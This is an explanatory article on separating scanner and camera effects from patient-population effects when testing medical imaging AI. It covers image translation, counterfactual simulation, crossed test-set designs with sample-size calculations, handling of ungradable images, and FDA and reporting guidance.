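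These changes are easy to repeat, but it is hard to choose an amount that noticeably affects the model without producing images that no scanner would make. The type of change can also be wrong. Random noise added to each pixel separately doesn't resemble CT noise, which has a complicated spatial structure because every pixel depends on many projections. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) concludes that imitating CT noise requires a simulation of the scanner's physics or a generative model.

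Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, compared a simulated change of kernel with a real one. In 155 nodules with both a soft-kernel and a sharp-kernel image, the real change altered the AI's diameter measurement by 0.27 millimetres on average, which moved eight nodules across a size limit that determines follow-up. The simulated change altered the diameter by about 1 millimetre, nearly four times as much, but it shifted a measure of fine texture only about an eighth as much as the real change did. The simulation therefore exaggerated the effect on diameter and understated the effect on texture, so adjusting its strength would not correct both. Some of the mismatch may come from the scans, since the simulation used a different collection.

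### Translating photographs between camera brands

A *generator*, a network that produces images, can learn how two cameras differ from photographs taken with each, without anyone specifying the blur or colour. *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used one to correct for a new camera. The researchers identified five camera brands in EyePACS, the American collection of retinal photographs, and trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy using only photographs from brand A. Its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.877 on other photographs from brand A, but between 0.737 and 0.811 on the other brands.

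They then trained a separate translator for each new brand. No eye had to be photographed twice. For a photograph b from brand B, generator G calculates a correction, and a second generator, F, does the reverse for a photograph a from brand A:

b_A = b + G(b) and a_B = a + F(a).

Training has three aims:

- **Resemblance.** Another network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish translated photographs from real ones of the target brand, while the generator learns to make them indistinguishable.
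- **A consistent round trip.** Translating a photograph to the other brand and back should restore it, so the two corrections should cancel: F(a) + G(a_B) ≈ 0.
- **No needless change.** G should add almost nothing to a photograph that already comes from brand A.

Yang and colleagues translated each new brand's photographs into the style of brand A and ran the original grading network on them.

| Brand | Kappa before translation | Loss compared with brand A | Kappa after translation | Change |
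|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.743 | 0.134 | 0.740 | −0.003 |
| C | 0.811 | 0.066 | 0.852 | +0.041 |
| D | 0.737 | 0.140 | 0.781 | +0.044 |
| E | 0.796 | 0.081 | 0.804 | +0.008 |

Translation recovered about a fifth of the average loss. An ordinary CycleGAN, which generates a whole new photograph instead of a correction, improved results for brands B and D but worsened them for C and E.

The original losses reflect differences in patients as well as cameras, because each brand was used on different patients. The gains are better evidence about the effect of image appearance, since the patients were the same before and after translation. But a translator that reduces haze would reduce it whether it came from the optics or from cataracts.

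This experiment corrects for a new camera rather than simulating one. A researcher would estimate the missing accuracy by using F to give brand A's photographs the style of brand B, then testing the grading network on them.

### How translation can add or remove disease

The discriminator compares whole collections of photographs, which differ in both cameras and patients. If brand B's patients are sicker, lesions help it recognise brand B. The generator can then make its output more convincing by adding lesions as well as changing the colours.

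Such a difference can be large. In a second collection that Yang and colleagues used, from more than 20 Chinese hospitals, 32% of the training photographs from one camera brand showed retinopathy that needed referral, compared with 65% of the photographs from another. If a generator translated 1,000 photographs from the first brand and matched the second brand's proportion exactly, it would have to add signs of disease to about 330 of the 680 healthy eyes. A perfect diagnostic model would flag those eyes, but their labels would still be "healthy", so its measured accuracy would be 67%. The drop of 33 percentage points would look like a camera effect even if the two cameras were identical, because the generator had copied the population difference into the images.

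The round-trip and no-change aims limit such alterations but don't rule them out. Yang and colleagues argue that adding only a limited correction prevents the generator from inventing lesions. However, their discriminator receives features from the retinopathy network along with colour information, which could make it sensitive to disease. The gains in kappa suggest that translation did not alter lesions on a large scale, but smaller changes remain possible.

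In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated the problem using simulated brain MRI. They trained CycleGANs to turn one type of MRI image into another. Half of the source images showed a tumour, while the share in the target images ranged from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. As that share rose, a separate classifier detected more tumours in the translated images. The generator removed tumours when no target image had one, and added them to healthy brains when every target image did.

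Training on real pairs reduced the problem. A network that minimised the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the target image showed the least bias, although it failed on tumours if it had seen none in training. Pairs are often available for only some devices. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* therefore combines paired images from the same manufacturer's kernels with unpaired images from different manufacturers. Giving both collections the same mix of ages and disease before training also partly helps, but it leaves unrecorded differences in place. A translator trained on the Canon and Nikon photographs that Tang compared could still learn differences between the patients photographed with each camera.

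### RadEdit: limiting the change with masks

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images in small steps. It can generate a new image from pure noise, optionally guided by a text prompt. It can also edit an existing image, but changing one feature tends to change others that usually occur with it. For example, when prompted to remove a collapsed lung, it may also remove the drain used to treat it.

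*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses two masks, which are outlines of regions in a chest X-ray, to control edits to the image. The prompt applies only inside the *edit mask*. After each editing step, the program restores the original content inside the *keep mask*. Anything outside both masks may change slightly so that the edit blends in.

Their acquisition test removed the signs of disease from existing images and kept the traces of their source, rather than simulating a new machine. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive X-rays from a Spanish collection and negative ones from Boston. It was 99.1% accurate on new images from the same two sources. They then erased the signs of COVID-19 from Spanish X-rays, which left 2,774 negative images with Spanish markers and framing. The classifier labelled only 5.5% of these correctly, so it had learned to recognise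 the source.

Poor editing could also have caused the failure. To check, the team trained a second classifier on positive and negative images from the Spanish collection alone. Its accuracy was 74.4% on the original test set and 76.0% on the edited images, which suggests that the edits had removed the disease convincingly. But the test doesn't show which traces the first classifier used, because everything outside the edited region stayed the same, including both the patient's build and the machine's contrast.

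The population test added abnormalities to healthy lungs while keeping the rest of the image nearly unchanged. It therefore approximates the other missing cell, the old device with a new population. The team tested two networks that outline the lungs. The edits stayed mostly within the lungs, so the team still used the original outlines as the reference.

| Added to the X-ray | Dice, trained mostly on healthy lungs | Dice, trained on varied lungs |
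|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| Fluid in the lung tissue | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| Pacemaker | 0.850 | 0.873 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) | 0.859 | 0.881 |

Both networks did worse, but the one trained on varied lungs declined less. Some of its decline may come from the editing. When the team added fluid with a method that uses no masks, that network's Dice score fell to about 0.80 because the edit had moved the edges of the lungs.

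### Counterfactual scanners and patients

A *counterfactual image* shows how a patient's image would have looked if one thing, such as the scanner, had been different. To produce one, software infers a code for everything about the image that the recorded causes don't explain, changes one of those causes, and generates the image again from the same code.

Stammel and colleagues used this method to simulate the X-ray and mammography machines in their comparison of matched patients. They trained the generator on images labelled with the machine but not the diagnosis. The X-ray labels also included the patient's sex. The table shows the average gap between the simulated change in performance and the change measured on real images. The last column gives the best result from five simple alterations, such as blur and gamma correction.

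| Simulated machine | Measure | Gap, counterfactual images | Gap, best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips X-ray | Average precision | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| IDC X-ray | Average precision | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Senograph 2000D mammography | AUC | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia mammography | AUC | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm mammography | AUC | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The counterfactual images were clearly closer to the real change than simple alterations were for only two of the five machines, but they were better at predicting which models and machines would have the larger losses. For the X-ray machines, the correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration. The counterfactual images also correctly predicted that models trained on Philips images would do better on IDC ones.

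This seems to support the explanation that the Philips machine shows pneumonia less clearly, since the simulation kept the patients the same. But the generator's causal diagram had no arrow for disease or age, so the generator could have learned the Philips patients' higher rate of pneumonia as part of the Philips style. The real comparison did not match patients on severity, so a hidden difference in severity could affect both results and make them agree.

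Other studies simulate a different patient instead of a different device. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) generated 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages. Their *flip rate* is the share of versions for which a model's decision differs from its decision on the original, and it can be calculated without diagnoses. To check their measures, they built models with known amounts of bias. On X-rays from another hospital, the flip rate was 14.3% for an ordinary model and 17.4% for the model with the strongest age bias. Some of the flips, even in the ordinary model, could occur because the generator changes disease along with age or sex. Ibrahim and colleagues advise using such measures to supplement external tests.

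Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tested whether their generator changed only what it was meant to change. They compared its output with the original when no change was requested, made changes and then reversed them, and used classifiers to check that the intended feature changed and the others did not. When the generator switched between the AP and PA views, the new view was correct in 99.6% of images, but the classifier for fluid around the lungs matched the original label in only 72.6%. It matched in 81% after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age. The classifier's own mistakes account for some of the disagreement, but a generator that alters the disease in even a few percent of images could produce a false device effect.

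### Checking a simulation against reality

The most direct way to check a simulation is with pairs of real scans, such as the rescanned slides of Ryu and colleagues. A researcher uses the scan from scanner A to simulate one from scanner B, then compares the model's scores on the simulated and real B scans. The comparison should cover individual patients as well as the average. If the real scanner lowers half the patients' scores by 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged, a simulation that lowers every score by 0.1 matches the average but is off by 0.1 for every patient.

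A simulation has to be accurate for the output that matters, such as a nodule's diameter or the model's diagnosis, and similar images don't guarantee this. Yadav and colleagues found that one family of networks produced the images most similar to the reference scans, while another gave the most reproducible measurements.

Clinicians can check whether signs of disease survive the simulation. They should mark lesions on original and simulated images without knowing which is which, and the sample should include healthy patients, since a generator can add lesions as well as remove them. Small lesions need particular attention because a translator might remove a microaneurysm as noise. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey, warns that some generators can also lose biological features specific to a patient. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and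 Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026), however, tested a newer MRI method on people with brain tumours or small areas of white-matter damage and found that it preserved the lesions. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) included radiologists' assessments of real and synthetic chest X-rays. Stammel and colleagues leave such an assessment to future work.

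Researchers can also compare the simulated loss of accuracy with the measured loss, as Stammel and colleagues did. A high correlation shows that the simulation ranks models correctly, but every simulated loss could still be half the true size. The measured loss should come from the same patients imaged on both devices, because a population difference could otherwise make a faulty simulation look right.

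Simulated changes in age or sex are harder to validate than simulated changes of device, because a hospital can scan one slide on two scanners but cannot photograph the same person at 40 and at 70 with nothing else changed.

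## Designing a test set that can separate the two

Collecting real images from the missing combinations of device and population avoids the doubts about simulation, but researchers must first plan which patients will be imaged on which device. The right plan depends on the decision the test will inform. In the table, A(d, p) is again the model's accuracy on device d in population p, and "old" refers to the hospital that supplied the training images.

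| Decision | Accuracies to compare |
|---|---|
| Whether to buy a new type of scanner for the original hospital | A(new, old) with A(old, old) |
| Whether to take the model and its usual camera to another country | A(old, new) with A(old, old) |
| Whether to use the model on another country's own cameras | A(new, new) with the lowest acceptable accuracy |
| Whether to replace the scanners at a hospital where accuracy is low | A(old, new) with A(new, new) |
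| Why accuracy fell | All four |

A company that will use the cameras already in place in another country needs only an ordinary external test. It needs to know why accuracy dropped only if the accuracy is too low.

### Imaging each population on each device

In a *crossed design*, researchers image patients from both populations on both devices, so the test set covers all four combinations of population and device. This is fairly easy with portable cameras, because each site can receive one of each type. For scanners that can't be moved, researchers need sites in each population that already own both types.

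Each site should assign patients to devices at random. If a second image does no harm, each patient can instead be imaged on both devices, in random order. Random assignment suits X-ray and CT because it exposes nobody to extra radiation.

If the labels come from doctors who each diagnose only patients in their own country, a difference in standards between countries will look like a population effect. One group of labellers should therefore grade images from all four cells, mixed together and with the site and device names removed.

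### How many patients a crossed design needs

Suppose each cell has n patients, all different people, and σ² is the variance of the outcome for one patient. Each cell's average then has a variance of σ²/n. The device effect averaged over the two populations is

½ · [A(new, old) − A(old, old) + A(new, new) − A(old, new)].

Halving each of the four terms divides its variance by four, so the variance of the estimated device effect is 4 × ¼ × σ²/n = σ²/n. The interaction adds and subtracts the same four terms without halving them, so its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction as large as the device effect therefore takes four times as many patients, and detecting one half that size takes sixteen times as many.

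For sensitivity, the outcome is 1 if the model detects the disease and 0 if not. At a sensitivity of 85%, σ² is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The standard error must be no more than the effect divided by 2.8 for the test set to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

| Effect to detect | Diseased patients per cell | Diseased patients in all |
|---|---|---|
| Average device effect of 5 points | 400 | 1,600 |
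| Interaction of 5 points | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 400 | 1,600 |

The same 1,600 patients are enough to estimate the average population effect just as precisely. A study with no patients from the new population imaged on the new device would need 2,400 patients to estimate both effects equally well, and it could not detect an interaction between them.

If 5% of people at a screening clinic have the disease, finding 400 cases per cell means imaging 8,000 people per cell. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* (Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2024) advises keeping the natural prevalence in a dataset meant to test real-world use. That is right for estimating the share of positive results that are correct, but to estimate sensitivity, researchers can recruit extra diseased patients, as long as they select them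 the same way for every cell.

Sourlos and colleagues also note that there is no standard way to calculate sample sizes for modern AI tools because the tools are so complex. That complexity matters less here, since the model is already trained and the calculation requires only the variance of its results.

Imaging each patient on both devices reduces the number of patients needed. If ρ is the correlation between a patient's two results, and each population supplies n patients, the variance of the interaction falls to 4σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With a correlation of 0.4, about the value in the earlier example of 200 eyes, detecting a 10-point interaction takes 240 diseased patients from each population, or 480 in total instead of 1,600.

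The planner also has to estimate how large the effects are, and published figures can mislead. Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* and report that performance fell by 10–25% on unseen populations. But in their abstract they include scanner hardware and imaging protocols among the causes of "cross-population" shift. Much of the drop may therefore have come from equipment, and the population effect alone could be smaller than 10%. A planner who assumed 10% could then recruit far too few patients to detect it.

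### Why two hospitals are not enough

Hospitals with the same device and similar patients can still differ in accuracy, for example because their staff position patients differently. Let τ be the standard deviation of these differences. If k hospitals supply m patients each, the variance of their average accuracy is

τ²/k + σ²/(km).

More patients per hospital shrink only the second term. The table uses τ = 4 percentage points and the same σ² as before.

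| Hospitals | Patients per hospital | Total patients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 1.5 points |

Spreading 400 patients over eight hospitals gives a more precise result than taking 4,000 from one. With a single hospital for each population, the 95% interval for the population effect would be about ±11 points even with unlimited patients. The analyst couldn't calculate that interval from the data, because τ can't be estimated with only one hospital per population.

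The estimate of the device effect is less affected if every hospital uses both devices, because whatever makes one hospital harder than another applies to both results and cancels out. The remaining uncertainty comes from how much the device effect varies between hospitals. A study with a limited budget should therefore compare devices within each hospital and spend what is left on adding hospitals.

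Machines of the same model can also differ. If a test set uses only one machine of each model, a faulty lamp or detector could be mistaken for a difference between models. The Stockholm pathology study guarded against this by including two scanners of the same model.

### Cheaper designs

A team that already has an external test set can add a *paired subset*. Suppose a new hospital has photographed 2,000 patients with its own camera, and the model's accuracy on them is 0.80, compared with 0.92 at the original hospital. The team borrows a camera of the old type and photographs 250 randomly chosen patients again. For these 250, accuracy is 0.82 with the new camera and 0.93 with the old one. The subset was slightly easier than the full set, so the team adds the paired difference of 0.11 to the full set's 0.80 and estimates A(old, new) as 0.91.

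The camera therefore accounts for 11 points of the drop in this population. The remaining point comes from the patients or from anything else that differs between the hospitals, such as the labels. The design leaves A(new, old) unknown, so it can't show whether the new camera would reduce accuracy as much at the original hospital. A second subset there would supply that value. Refusals can bias the result if frail patients decline a second photograph, because the subset then leaves out people for whom the camera may matter most. Comparing the subset's ages, severity and new-camera accuracy with those of the full set would reveal some of this bias.

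Two clinics with different cameras can *swap* them halfway through a study.

| | First six months | Next six months | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | Camera A, 0.90 | Camera B, 0.83 | −0.07 |
| Clinic 2 | Camera B, 0.80 | Camera A, 0.85 | +0.05 |

Let d be the effect on accuracy of replacing camera A with camera B, and t the effect of any change over time that affects both clinics. Accuracy changes by d + t at clinic 1 and by −d + t at clinic 2. Half the difference between the two changes gives d = −0.06, and half their sum gives t = −0.01.

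The same numbers fit a camera effect of −0.07 at clinic 1 and −0.05 at clinic 2, with no change over time. The average camera effect is −0.06 either way, but a single swap can't distinguish an interaction from a trend. Swapping the cameras back for a third period can distinguish them if the trend is steady. The design fails if patients follow the better camera to the other clinic. Unfamiliarity with the camera can lower accuracy in the first weeks after a swap, so the researchers should decide in advance whether to leave those weeks out.

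The cheapest option uses a *device upgrade* on a known date and often needs only archived images. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.84 at the clinic that upgraded, and from 0.88 to 0.86 at a comparison clinic that kept its device. The estimated device effect is

(0.84 − 0.90) − (0.86 − 0.88) = −0.04.

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that accuracy at both clinics would have changed by the same amount without the upgrade. This assumption is more believable if monthly accuracy at the two clinics moved in parallel before the upgrade. The estimate applies only to the patients of the clinic that upgraded. It is wrong if something else changed there at the same time, such as the rules for referring patients.

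### What to record for each image

Missing information limited many of the comparisons between devices and populations. The São Paulo files, for example, record the camera but not the clinic. The table lists the fields a test set needs and a confounding problem that each can expose.

| Field | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Device model and serial number | One group of patients had mostly one machine, or one faulty unit lowered a model's results |
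| Software version | An update changed the images when the patients also changed |
| Settings, protocol and view | Staff imaged larger or frailer patients differently on the same machine |
| Operator | One clinic's poor framing looks like a fault of its camera |
| Site | Only one clinic used a particular device |
| Date | Referral habits changed between the old scanner and the new one |
| Quality grade and its cause | Unusable images were concentrated on one device or in one group |
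| Reason for imaging | One machine served screening, the other patients with symptoms |
| Age, sex, ancestry and other illnesses | One device had more older patients or more people with cataracts |
| Severity of disease | One device had more mild cases, which are harder to detect |
| Labeller and labelling method | Different people or programs diagnosed each group |

Each image also needs a coded patient number so that the analyst can group images of the same person. The severity grade should come from a source other than the image under test. Sourlos and colleagues recommend storing patients' demographics and relevant clinical history, and suggest recording whether a person, a program or both produced each label.

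Privacy rules can conflict with this list. For instance, the São Paulo team removed the examination dates. Replacing each date with the number of months before or after a device was installed would keep most of what an analyst needs and reveal less about the patient.

Before running the model, the analyst should count the images for each combination of device and patient group. The count takes minutes and shows which combinations are missing while there may still be time to recruit more patients.

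### Images that nobody can read

If one device produces more ungradable images than another, excluding those images hides part of the device's effect. Suppose two cameras each photograph 200 patients with a disease and 800 without it. In each group, 2% of camera A's photographs and 20% of camera B's are ungradable. On the gradable photographs, the model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity with either camera.

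| How the analyst treats ungradable photographs | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Specificity, A | Specificity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes them | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Counts them as wrong answers | 88% | 72% | 93% | 76% |
| Counts them as referrals to a specialist | 90% | 92% | 93% | 76% |

The two cameras look identical when ungradable photographs are excluded. If the clinic refers everyone with an ungradable photograph to a specialist, it misses slightly fewer people with the disease using camera B than using camera A, but refers far more healthy people. If it sends them home, it misses more than a quarter of the people with the disease using camera B.

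Excluding ungradable photographs can also undo random assignment. Suppose cataracts make photographs ungradable on camera B but not on camera A. Random assignment made the two groups of patients alike, but after exclusion camera B's group has fewer people with cataracts. The remaining patients on B may be younger and easier to diagnose, which would make the camera look better than it is.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns medical device companies about a similar problem in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft gives the example of two smartphone tools for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model. One tool rejects more images as low quality and seems more accurate, because some of the rejected images are good pictures of difficult cases. The draft recommends reporting the share of images rejected and recalculating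 the results as if the model had misclassified all of them, as in the second row of the table.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The FDA draft recommends reporting much of the information an analyst would need to separate the two effects. Companies should describe the test patients' demographics and disease, the equipment and protocols, and the sites. Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and the draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Companies should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment (for example, "camera brand"). These subgroups don't have to be large enough for a statistical test unless the company makes a specific claim about one of them.

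The draft's recommendations on validation do not ask companies to separate equipment effects from population effects, and they even list acquisition equipment under "relevant population characteristics". For data from outside the United States, the draft asks how the patients, the disease and medical practice compare with those in America, but it doesn't ask about equipment. It warns that a model can learn misleading patterns when different groups of patients tend to come from different sites. It also recommends, where feasible, repeat measurements of the same patient with different operators and devices. These measurements could isolate the device effect, although the draft presents them as a way to measure the precision of the output.

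The FDA's guidance would not be legally binding even in its final form. The agency put finalising it on the lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months.

Two checklists cover what researchers should report in a published study. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, updated by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), has 44 items for imaging research. It recommends the term "external testing" for a test on completely separate data, such as images from another institution. A test set in which both the equipment and the patients change fits that description. STARD-AI, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, followed in September 2025, according to the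 EQUATOR Network's record *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Both checklists improve how a study is described, but they don't determine which patients are imaged on which device.

Even complete reporting can leave equipment and population effects mixed if each characteristic has its own table. If a clinic used camera B for every older patient and camera A for every younger one, a table by age and a table by camera would show the same two accuracies. A single table of age by camera, with the number of patients in each cell, would show that two of the four cells are empty.
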